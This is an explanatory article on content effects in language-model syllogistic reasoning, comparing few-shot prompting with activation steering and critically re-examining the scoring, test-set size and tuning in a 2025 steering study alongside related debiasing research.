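# Few-shot examples and activation steering as corrections for reasoning biases in language models

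## Reasoning biases, few-shot examples and activations

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text from the words it receives. This lets it answer questions, including questions in logic, where its mistakes are systematic. Models tend to call an argument valid when most people know its conclusion to be true, even if the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, and invalid when the conclusion is absurd, even if it does follow.

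Some researchers try to correct reasoning biases by retraining the model. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) instead translates each argument into formal logic and checks it with a theorem prover. Two lighter corrections leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. A user can add solved examples to the prompt, the text the model receives. Someone with access to the model's internals can also use activation steering, which changes the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt.

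### Validity and plausibility

Most experiments on this bias use syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which relate three terms using "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". One term appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, count 64 possible pairs of premises, of which 27 yield a valid conclusion and 37 yield none.

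Validity is the property of an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises, whatever they are about. Plausibility is a matter of whether a statement agrees with what is true in the world. It comes in degrees, but Bertolazzi and colleagues treat it as a yes-or-no question and sort each argument by its conclusion alone. Since an argument can have either property without the other, there are four kinds of syllogism. The examples are theirs:

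| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The argument about canines and cats is valid, although it looks wrong. Any canine is a cat by the first premise and a dog by the second, so at least one dog is a cat. (This needs at least one canine to exist, and Bertolazzi and colleagues assume that no term is empty.) The argument that begins "No dogs are cats" is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are all true. If "teapots" replaces "canines", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes "some dogs are teapots", which is false.

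A reader who ignored the premises and asked only whether the conclusion was true would still get two of the four kinds of argument right: valid arguments with plausible conclusions and invalid arguments with implausible ones. These are belief-consistent items. The same shortcut always gives the wrong answer on the other two kinds, the belief-conflict items. A high score on belief-consistent items is therefore weak evidence of logical ability, and the experiments depend on the results for belief-conflict items.

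### The content effect in people and in models

The content effect is the influence of plausibility on a judgement that should depend on validity alone. Psychologists knew of it in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) cite reports going back to 1928, though they fault many for poorly worded problems, weak effects or missing controls.

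In their own first experiment, 24 undergraduates each read four prose passages of about 80 words and decided whether a conclusion followed from each. The conclusions came in pairs that differed only in the order of their terms, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", which people believe, and "some cigarettes are not addictive", which they do not. The students accepted 92% of the believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. They accepted 46% of the unbelievable conclusions when the argument was valid and 8% when it was invalid. They were right on 27% of belief-conflict items, where logic and belief led to different answers, and on 92% of belief-consistent items.

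Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, found a milder form of the same bias, with 48% and 43% correct on belief-conflict items. In the second of these, Evans and colleagues had rewritten the instructions to stress that "yes" was the right answer if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but the bias remained. In all three experiments the bias was larger on invalid arguments than on valid ones, although in the third this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Psychologists have since studied this difference extensively, according to *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*.

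Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) studied the question in language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. For the journal version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), they gave people and models the same newly written problems, which could not have been in the models' training data. The main comparison covered five models: Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the content supported the logic. The most common error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable, as the students did in 1983.

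The effect of content varied with the difficulty of the task. On one-step inferences such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles", people and models did well, and Lampinen and colleagues detected no significant effect of content on accuracy. On the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule, realistic rules were generally easier than arbitrary ones. Larger models tended to be more accurate overall but did not necessarily show weaker content effects.

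Lampinen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for how language models acquire this bias and do not choose between them. Models may copy the faulty inferences of the people who wrote the training text, or they may develop the bias independently, because most text is believable and preferring believable continuations improves their predictions.

The effect also appears in newer models. Bertolazzi and colleagues found it in all ten open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) that they tested without examples or written reasoning. These models had 4 to 32 billion parameters. In 2026, SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a task on reducing the effect across several languages. None of these measurements covers the largest commercial systems of 2026, so they do not show how strong the effect is there.

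### A score for the content effect

To compare models, Bertolazzi and colleagues reduce the effect to one number. They measure a model's accuracy separately on the four kinds of syllogism and take two differences. For valid arguments, they subtract accuracy on implausible conclusions from accuracy on plausible ones. For invalid arguments the subtraction runs the other way, since there an implausible conclusion is the one that helps. The score is the mean of the two:

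content effect = ½ × [(valid-plausible − valid-implausible) + (invalid-implausible − invalid-plausible)]

Their test set comes from 1,280 syllogisms built on ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They held back 30% for testing, which leaves roughly a hundred arguments of each kind. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, gave these results when it had to answer at once and saw no examples:

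| | Plausible | Implausible | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 100.00% | 60.92% | 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08 |
| **Invalid** | 67.50% | 98.04% | 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 |

The mean of 39.08 and 30.54 is 34.81 points, or 0.348 on a scale where 100 points equal 1. Subtracting the average of the two belief-conflict figures (64.21%) from the average of the two belief-consistent figures (99.02%) gives the same result. Overall accuracy was 81.62%, which looks respectable, but nearly all the errors were in the belief-conflict cases.

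A score of 1 means plausibility alone decides the answer. A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction. Across the ten models, the scores ran from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B. For the 1983 acceptance rates, the formula gives 0.65 for the students in the first experiment and roughly 0.4 and 0.5 for those in the later two. The problems differed too much to rank people against models, but the effect in Qwen2.5-32B is clearly not small by human standards.

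A model can have a low content effect score and still reason badly. A model that answered "valid" to everything would get every valid argument right and every invalid one wrong, so both gaps would be zero, and so would its content effect. The score cannot detect this tendency to give the same answer whatever the question, which is called label bias. The score and accuracy should therefore be read together, since neither is very informative without the other. Other researchers compute the "content effect" differently, so their figures are not interchangeable with these.

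Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. When Bertolazzi and colleagues had it reason in writing first, a method known as chain of thought, the score fell to 0.096 and accuracy rose to 94.60%. This large improvement may not hold everywhere. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning frequently carried the same bias, even though the prompt explicitly told the model to ignore plausibility. The steps looked logical but ended by justifying the plausible answer.

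### Few-shot examples

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and a question, with no solved examples. The prompt that produced the 0.348 result told the model to reply only "valid" or "invalid". It explained that "valid" was the answer if the conclusion logically followed from the premises, so the model had the rule, much as the students did.

Few-shot prompting puts solved cases, also called demonstrations or in-context examples, before the question. The prompt shows a handful of arguments, each followed by its correct label, and then the argument that the model is to judge. The method is appealing because writing a few examples takes minutes and it works with any model that accepts text, including commercial models whose internals users can't access.

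Unlike training, which makes lasting changes to a model's weights, few-shot examples leave the weights unchanged and influence the model only while they are in the prompt. A solved example gives the right answer for one argument without stating a rule, so how the model handles the next argument depends on what it computes from the example.

### Activations and steering vectors

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list that often contains thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Qwen2.5-32B has 64). An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

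Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it (*[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026)). Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of neural networks, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea. Within a layer, attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a second component processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. For a question about validity, the answer depends on whether "valid" or "invalid" gets the higher probability.

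Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can add something too. A steering vector is a vector added to activations while the model runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. In symbols:

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The number α is the steering strength. Suppose an activation has three entries instead of thousands and equals (2, −1, 0.5). If the steering vector is (0.4, 0, −1) and α is 1.5, adding α times the vector gives a new activation of (2.6, −1, −1), which then affects every later layer. A larger α steers more strongly, a negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves the activation unchanged. Researchers usually obtain the vector by comparing the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs.

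Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights, and the model behaves as before once the researcher stops adding the vector. But the researcher must be able to modify the model's activations at a particular layer, so the experiments use open-weight models.

Few-shot examples and steering vectors both act on activations. Examples do so indirectly, since attention carries information from their tokens to the token where the model gives its answer, and the model's weights determine what information is carried. A steering vector changes the activations directly, and the researcher decides what to add and where. This difference seems to matter in practice. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering reduced the content effect more effectively than four solved examples did.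 Why might a model still make the same error after processing several correct answers, and what changes when someone alters its activations instead?

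## The experiment that compared four examples with a steering vector

The finding that steering reduced the content effect more than solved examples did comes from a single experiment. Valentino and colleagues released the results as a preprint in 2025 and presented them in Singapore in January 2026 at AAAI, a large annual AI conference. They tested eight models on the same kind of logic problem with four examples in the prompt, with a steering vector, and with neither. The examples did badly and the vector mostly did well. But steering used far more labelled data than the examples did, and the score used to compare them combines two kinds of error.

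### The arguments

The dataset contains about 16,000 syllogisms, which a program generated from 24 patterns such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The program replaced the letters with nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, so that apples come under edible fruits and edible fruits under fruits. This produces valid arguments that are also true:

All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. So all apples are fruits.

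One of the invalid arguments uses the same three sentences in a different order:

All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. So all edible fruits are fruits.

Every sentence is still true, but both premises are about apples, so nothing follows about edible fruits in general. A model can distinguish these two arguments only by their structure, not by their vocabulary or the truth of their sentences.

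The implausible arguments have the same structures but absurd content, such as "All apples are institutions. All vegetations are institutions. So all apples are vegetations." The premises here are absurd, but the conclusion is clumsy and not far from true. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted arguments by the conclusion alone, so "implausible" has a slightly different meaning in the two datasets.

### The two corrections

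The eight models came from Meta's Llama family (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). All had extra training to follow instructions. The prompts asked whether the argument was valid and ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The argument is logically", for the model to complete.

In the few-shot condition, the prompt also contained four solved arguments, chosen at random from the training set. Valentino and colleagues do not say whether they used the same four arguments for every question or drew new ones each time.

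To build the steering vector, the researchers ran each model on 2,400 training arguments and recorded its activations. They subtracted the average of the activations that led to wrong answers from the average of those that led to correct answers. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at the last token of each test question, roughly three quarters of the way through the model's layers. This was static steering, with the same vector and strength for every question. They tried strengths (α) from −3 to 3 and reported the best one for each model.

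The paper reports a test set of 2,400 arguments, but some of its published accuracies are impossible with that number. For example, 78.27% of 2,400 is 1,878.48 arguments. Every accuracy in the table below corresponds to a whole number of arguments out of 1,040, so the results may come from a smaller test set. The biggest differences would still be convincing with 1,040 arguments, but differences of a point or two would be less certain.

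### What happened to accuracy and the content effect

The table shows results for seven of the models, prompted without examples, before and after steering. Accuracy is in per cent, and the content effect is in points on the paper's own score.

| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot | Content effect, zero-shot | Accuracy, steered | Content effect, steered | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.17 | 44.04 | 73.56 | 6.35 | −0.9 |
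| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79 | 17.50 | 77.79 | 17.50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.27 | 30.77 | 85.10 | 14.04 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.27 | 32.43 | 74.13 | 20.83 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00 | 8.46 | 83.27 | 1.92 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.67 | 14.42 | 77.79 | 12.88 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.29 | 7.12 | 85.29 | 7.12 | 0 |

Steering helped the smallest Llama model most, raising its accuracy by 15 points and reducing its content effect by 38 points. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on both measures. Gemma 2 9B became less biased but slightly less accurate. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no steering strength improved on the unsteered model, although conditional steering, in which the sign of α depends on the input, later helped both. Valentino and colleagues listed Qwen 2.5 7B among the models that improved substantially.

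Adding the four examples lowered accuracy in six of the eight models and raised the content effect in six of the eight. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 78.27% to 40.58%. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell from 75.67% to 51.92%, and its content effect rose from 14.42 to 65.12. With steering instead of examples, the same Qwen model had an accuracy of 77.79% and a content effect of 12.88.

Not every model got worse with examples. In Gemma 2 2B, the content effect was 32.43 with no correction and 20.83 at the best steering strength, and four random examples brought it below 20.83. Valentino and colleagues nevertheless conclude that examples are "not sufficient to mitigate content effect biases", and the figures for most of their models support that conclusion.

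### A score that includes label bias

In these results, Valentino and colleagues measure the content effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues, whose score ignores label bias. Valentino and colleagues also include the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, which is at its maximum when a model always gives the same answer.

They describe their score as the average of two components. The cross-plausibility component is the difference in overall accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments. The intra-plausibility component is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, which gives one gap for plausible arguments and another for implausible ones. Their description doesn't make clear whether these two gaps count as one component or as two separate terms in the average.

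How the gaps are averaged changes the score. For the model that always answers "valid", both intra-plausibility gaps are 100 points. The cross-plausibility gap is 0, because the model gets half of the plausible arguments and half of the implausible ones right. Averaging the two intra-plausibility gaps first, and then averaging the result with the cross-plausibility gap, gives (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. Counting all three gaps equally gives (100 + 100 + 0) / 3 = 66.7.

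A model that ignored logic and called an argument valid whenever it was plausible would get the same scores. It would be right on plausible valid arguments and wrong on plausible invalid ones, a gap of 100. It would be wrong on implausible valid arguments and right on implausible invalid ones, which is another gap of 100. Its accuracy would again be 50% for both plausible and implausible arguments, so the cross-plausibility gap would be 0. As described, the score can't distinguish a model that is completely biased by content from one that gives the same answer to everything.

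SemEval's 2026 competition, which Valentino helped to organise, used a clearer definition. It averages the plausibility gap, measured separately for valid and invalid arguments as Bertolazzi and colleagues do, with the intra-plausibility component. The organisers state that the first half measures bias from plausibility and the second measures bias towards a particular label. The table shows how the two extreme models score under each method, on a scale of 0 to 100, with equal numbers of all four kinds of argument.

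| Score | Always answers "valid" | Follows plausibility alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | 0 | 100 |
| Valentino and colleagues, two components | 50 | 50 |
| Valentino and colleagues, three equal gaps | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SemEval 2026 | 50 | 100 |

### What happened to Qwen 2.5 1.5B?

With four examples in the prompt, this model had an accuracy of 51.92% and a content effect of 65.12. The two-component average can't have produced that content effect, because it can't exceed 50 when the groups are equal in size. An average of three equally weighted gaps could have produced it, and 65.12 is very close to that average's maximum of 66.7.

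If that was the method, the two intra-plausibility gaps must average at least 95 points to produce 65.12. The model therefore gave the same answer to nearly every plausible argument, and the same answer to nearly every implausible one. Those two answers were either the same, which is label bias, or opposite, which means the model answered almost entirely according to plausibility.

Label bias seems the more likely explanation. Without examples, the model was right about three quarters of the time and had a fairly low content effect, so it would be odd for four correct solutions to make it rely on plausibility alone. Repeating one answer is a more common failure, and a later section explains how examples can cause it. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) reports this failure on a similar set of syllogisms, where Llama-2, an older Meta model, answered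 "no" to every question. Llama-2's accuracy was at chance, and no form of steering helped.

This is an inference from two published numbers, and it depends on how the scores were averaged. If the 2025 experiment already used the definition that SemEval later adopted, a model that always gave one answer would score only 50, and a score of 65.12 would mean that plausibility influenced some of the model's answers. A model that called every plausible argument valid, along with 35% of the implausible ones, would score 65 and be right half the time. The model's accuracy on each of the four kinds of argument would show which reading is correct. Under either reading, the model had almost stopped distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones.

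### Steering and the same ambiguity

The mixed score affects the successes of steering as well as the failures of examples. Valentino and colleagues found that negative values of α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive values raised it on invalid ones. The vector therefore worked partly by shifting the model's answers toward "valid" or "invalid", depending on the sign of α.

The best strength for Llama 3.2 1B fits this description. The model did best at α = −0.9, which pushed its activations in the opposite direction to the vector, even though the vector points from the model's wrong answers towards its right ones. This makes little sense if the vector represents better reasoning, but is easier to explain if the model was answering "invalid" too often and the negative push made it say "valid" more.

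The way the vector was built could produce such a dial. If a model says "invalid" too often, most of its correct answers will be on invalid arguments and most of its errors on valid ones. Subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other then captures the difference between invalid and valid arguments, along with whatever distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

Correcting a label bias is still useful, and accuracy on the test did rise by 15 points. But the drop from 44.04 to 6.35 does not show that the influence of plausibility fell by that much. The score that Bertolazzi and colleagues use would help show how much of the change came from correcting the label bias and how much from reducing the influence of plausibility.

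### Accuracy below one half

Neither a bias toward one answer nor reliance on plausibility alone explains Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy of 40.58%. On a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. A model that follows plausibility alone also scores 50%, provided the four kinds of argument are equally common. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since random guessing on 1,040 questions would rarely produce a score more than about 3 points from 50%.

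One possibility is that the marking program could not read many of the model's replies. After four solved examples, a model may answer in an unexpected format or start writing a fifth argument instead of giving a verdict. If the program counted every reply without "valid" or "invalid" as wrong, accuracy could fall well below 50% even if the model's reasoning had not changed. In describing their metrics, Valentino and colleagues do not say how they treated such replies.

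The model may also have inverted its answers, saying "valid" when it should have said "invalid" more often than the reverse. Or the test set may have contained more of one label than the other, in which case a model that always gave the same answer could score below 50%. If the answers were unreadable, a clearer prompt or a more tolerant marking program might be enough. Inverted answers would mean that the examples had disrupted the model's judgement.

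An unreadable reply is still a failure for someone who needs a usable answer, but it is much weaker evidence that examples strengthen the bias. This matters because the fall of almost 38 points is the experiment's most dramatic result against examples.

### Four examples against 2,400

Steering had access to 2,400 labelled arguments and the few-shot prompt to four. Both sets came from the same training set, so neither correction had data that was more relevant. But the prompt depends heavily on which four arguments it contains, whereas any single argument has very little effect on a vector averaged over thousands.

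How representative would four random arguments be? Suppose the training set has equal numbers of all four kinds. Then:

- About 9% of random draws contain one argument of each kind.
- In about 63%, one label appears more often than the other.
- In 12.5%, all four arguments have the same label, so the prompt contains no example of the other answer.
- In about 6%, there are no belief-conflict items, and a model could explain every answer by plausibility alone.

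A person writing the prompt by hand would avoid most of these problems. They would probably use both labels equally often and include at least one valid but absurd argument. The few-shot condition therefore represents examples chosen without considering the bias they were meant to correct.

The two corrections also differed in how much tuning they received. Valentino and colleagues varied the steering strength α on the test set and reported the best value for each model. They describe no validation set, a separate group of questions for choosing such settings. The best strengths in the table are all multiples of 0.3, which suggests they tried about 21 settings between −3 and 3. These included α = 0, which means no steering, so the best setting could never do worse than the unsteered model on the measure used to choose it. This happened with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, whose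 "steered" results are the original ones.

No one did the same for the few-shot prompt by choosing the best of 21 sets of examples or returning to the zero-shot prompt when the examples lowered accuracy. With that fallback, six of the eight models would have kept their original accuracy.

Choosing the steering strength on the test set can't explain the largest gains. With over a thousand questions, choosing among 21 strengths might add a point or two by luck, but not the 15 points that Llama 3.2 1B gained, and very probably not the 7 points that Llama 3.1 8B gained. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gained only 2.12 points in accuracy and its content effect fell by 1.54 points, so some or all of its improvement could disappear on new questions.

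The test questions also came from the same generator as the arguments used to build the vector. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* suggests that this matters. In that study, the content gap in a Qwen3 model disappeared when the researchers removed the part of its activations that tracked believability, but this worked only when they derived that part from the same kind of syllogism as the test questions.

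### A ratio with no upper limit

To choose between steering strengths, Valentino and colleagues divided accuracy by the content effect. For Gemma 2 9B, steering raised this ratio by 332%, from 85.00 / 8.46 = 10.05 to 83.27 / 1.92 = 43.37, although accuracy fell.

The ratio grows without limit as the content effect approaches zero, and is undefined at zero. If Gemma's content effect had been one point lower, 0.92 instead of 1.92, the ratio would have been about 91. Small random differences in the content effect therefore change the ratio far more for models with little bias than for models with a lot of it.

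Even a model with no bias would show some content effect by chance, because its accuracy on the four groups would never be exactly equal. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* derives the expected size of this effect for the SemEval version of the score:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

Here *a* is the model's accuracy as a fraction and *N* is the number of arguments of each kind. With 2,400 arguments, *N* is 600. At Gemma's steered accuracy of 83.27%, the formula gives about 1.7, close to the model's measured bias of 1.92. By this estimate, steering removed nearly all the bias that the test could detect. That is a strong result, but the value of 43.37 is mostly due to chance variation of a fraction of a point in the measured bias.

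The ratio can rank models poorly. By the same formula, a program that tossed a coin for each answer would have an accuracy of 50% and an expected content effect of about 2.3, for a ratio of roughly 22. With 1,040 arguments, the ratio would be about 14. Both ratios are higher than that of any unsteered model in the table. The highest of those is 11.99, for Qwen 2.5 3B, which has an accuracy of 85%.

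A similar problem appears when steering is added to the few-shot prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. At the strength reported as best, accuracy fell from 40.58% to 30.67%, yet the ratio improved. The ratio improves whenever the content effect shrinks by a larger proportion than accuracy, which here fell by about 24%. Steering therefore counted as a success even though the model answered more than two thirds of the yes-or-no questions incorrectly.

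The SemEval competition announced the same ratio for its rankings but calculated the final scores as accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)). Adding 1 to the natural logarithm prevents division by zero, and the logarithm reduces the reward for very small content effects. With this formula, steering improves Gemma 2 9B's score in the 2025 results by about 54% instead of 332%, and Llama 3.2 1B's by about 103% instead of 777%.

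The revised formula is not stable either. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a simulated system with high accuracy and no content effect, tested on 1,000 arguments. Changing one correct answer to a wrong one lowered its score by more than 15 points. Accuracy and the content effect are easier to interpret when reported separately, and reporting accuracy for each of the four kinds of argument would be even better.

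### How far the result reaches

The fall in accuracy in six of the eight models does not depend on the ratio or on how the content effect is averaged. Even if unreadable answers caused part of the fall, adding four random examples to these prompts usually gave worse results than adding none, so the examples were an unreliable correction in this experiment. Steering clearly improved accuracy in two of the seven models in the table and changed it little or not at all in most of the others.

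The case against examples in general is much weaker, because the experiment included only one number of examples, one way of choosing them, and models with at most 9 billion parameters. A fairer test would balance the labels and include belief-conflict items in every prompt. It would also tune the examples as much as the vector, for instance by trying 21 sets of four and choosing the best on a separate group of questions, with the zero-shot prompt as a fallback.

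## What other studies found when examples were used against a bias

Examples can fail as a correction by leaving the bias in place or by lowering accuracy on the whole task. Valentino and colleagues saw each failure in most of their models, but in other studies the two often did not occur together. Five examples removed most of one model's measured content effect without improving its logic much, and three examples made a group of models less accurate while hardly changing their bias. In another study, examples helped most of the models.

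### Syllogisms with invented words

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024), one of the earlier studies, reports the most favourable result for using examples on syllogisms. It tested Llama 3 8B and Pythia 1.4B, a much smaller research model, in versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each question gave two premises and nine options: eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows".

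The few-shot prompts contained five solved syllogisms built from invented words, so the examples were neither plausible nor implausible. In one condition all five had the same logical pattern as the test question, and in the other they had different patterns. The test questions used real words. These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

| Test questions | Zero-shot | Five examples, different patterns | Five examples, same pattern |
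|---|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusion, plausible | 70.74 | 67.53 | 77.16 |
| Valid conclusion, implausible | 52.59 | 62.96 | 73.09 |
| Gap in points | 18.15 | 4.57 | 4.07 |
| No valid conclusion | 0.83 | 1.85 | 1.39 |

Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi found that examples shrank the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible conclusions by about three quarters, even when the examples had different patterns from the question. As a share of accuracy on plausible items, the gap fell from 25.7% zero-shot to between 5% and 7% with examples. (One of their tables lists the zero-shot figure as 10.44%, but that doesn't match the accuracies beside it.) They conclude correctly that examples do not eliminate the content effect, but this understates a large reduction.

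The results in the last row of the table, for premises from which nothing follows, are much worse. The model almost never answered "nothing follows", even in the same-pattern condition, where all five examples had that answer. The examples therefore corrected the bias on valid syllogisms but had almost no effect on a different one, the tendency to avoid answering "nothing follows". Since most of the 64 premise pairs have no valid conclusion, overall accuracy on plausible items barely changed, from 30.31% to 29.58% with different-pattern examples and 33.39% with same-pattern examples.

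The examples changed which mistakes the model made. According to the atmosphere theory from psychology, people choose a conclusion whose quantifier matches those in the premises, so two premises with "some" suggest a conclusion with "some". Without examples, this theory predicted 83% of Llama's errors on invalid premises. With examples, it predicted 62% or 48%, depending on the condition, although the number of errors was almost the same.

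Pythia behaved differently. Without examples, it was 1.85 points more accurate on implausible conclusions than on plausible ones, but with examples it was 4.69 or 6.16 points less accurate on them. The examples therefore seem to have introduced a small content effect, while its overall accuracy rose from 14.22% to as much as 22.55%. Neither change is very reliable. The results for implausible items varied a lot between runs in the same-pattern condition, and the marking counted a reply as correct if it included at least one right conclusion. Pythia contradicted itself in 19% of its replies without examples and 28% with them, and listing several incompatible conclusions gives a model more chances to include the right one.

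Two features of the study limit the comparison with later work. The zero-shot prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the description of the few-shot prompt doesn't mention this, so the two prompts may have differed in more than the examples. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi also measured the content effect only on valid syllogisms, so their score leaves out the most common error in people, which is accepting a believable conclusion that doesn't follow.

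Still, this result contrasts sharply with that of Valentino and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model here, became far less accurate when given four examples in ordinary words. The two experiments differ in the wording of the examples, the answer format and the models' training, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Given these conflicting results, "a few examples" is too broad a description of the correction for us to draw a general conclusion about it.

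### Anchoring, framing and other decision biases

Language models also show biases known from psychological studies of decision-making. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number or judgement, even an irrelevant one. Framing occurs when an answer changes because the same facts are worded differently. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight such biases and found answers consistent with them in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

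In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) based their tests on university admissions. To test framing, they described an applicant and asked either "would you admit this student?" or "would you reject this student?" To test anchoring, they showed the model a series of applicants, kept its earlier decisions in the prompt, and changed the order to see whether its decision about the same applicant changed.

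Echterhoff and colleagues compared several debiasing prompts in both zero-shot and few-shot form. In their proposed method, selfhelp, the model gets no examples and rewrites the biased prompt before answering it. This appeals to them partly because nobody has to write examples by hand for each bias. Their anchoring test also suggests a reason for caution about examples. In that test, a list of earlier cases with decisions attached biases the model, and a few-shot prompt has the same form.

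Much of the other evidence on decision biases concerns instructions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B with prompts that warned against a bias but contained no solved cases. They grouped the biases into four families, and the results differed sharply between them:

| Family | A typical test | Change with the debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|
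| Judgement | Estimate a product's chances after reading about one competitor's success | −4.4 points |
| Information processing | Choose the better of two answers, shown in either order | −1.1 points |
| Social | Decide who did something when the text doesn't say | +5.9 points |
| Response | Answer an opinion question without favouring the first option | +40.5 points |

A positive number means that the prompt reduced the bias. The average for judgement also combines very different results. The score rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing, but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon.

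For the judgement family, "accuracy" means agreement with the answer the model gave without the biasing sentence. An instruction to think carefully could lower this score by making every estimate more cautious, even if the biasing sentence had lost its influence. The score may therefore overstate how badly the prompt backfired.

The success on response bias is also hard to attribute to the instruction. The uncorrected version kept the options in a fixed order, such as "get better", "stay the same", "get worse". In the corrected version, Huang and colleagues shuffled the options and added a note that the order was random. Shuffling alone would stop a model that preferred "get better" from always choosing the first option, which may explain part of the 40.5-point gain. In the social family, the prompt told the model to say "unknown" if unsure, which is the correct answer to the ambiguous questions.

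Two other studies found similar limits. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that none of the corrections tested removed anchoring, though reasoning before answering helped most. *DeFrame* (2026) examines framing in tests of social bias across eight models. It reports that existing debiasing prompts could lower the average bias without closing the gap between positively and negatively worded questions, and sometimes widened it.

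These results show that a prompt can reduce one bias and worsen a related one, so a result for syllogisms may not hold for anchoring. They are not strong evidence against few-shot examples, because an instruction and a solved example give the model different information.

### Shoot-outs with altered rules

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game instead of an argument to test whether knowledge of the world interferes with following stated rules. The prompt describes a soccer shoot-out in which each side takes five shots, and the model has to name the winner. Under the ordinary rules, a hit scores a point. In altered versions, where the counting is just as easy, a miss scores the point, the lowest score wins, teams earn ice cream instead of points, or players shoot the net at the ball.

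There were seven sets of rules and 14 models, with 100 questions for each combination. The few-shot prompt added three correctly solved games under the same rules as the question. This should have been a helpful kind of example, since it showed the unusual rule in use. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 94.6% to 81.8% on average. The figures below, in per cent, compare the ordinary rules with the version in which misses score:

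| Model | Ordinary rules, zero-shot | Ordinary rules, three examples | Misses score, zero-shot | Misses score, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 81 | 37 | 48 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94 | 83 | 89 | 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 92 | 91 | 74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 79 | 99 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| Average of all 14 | 96.4 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 77.8 |

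Averaged over the seven sets of rules, twelve models lost between 2 and 38 points. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed.

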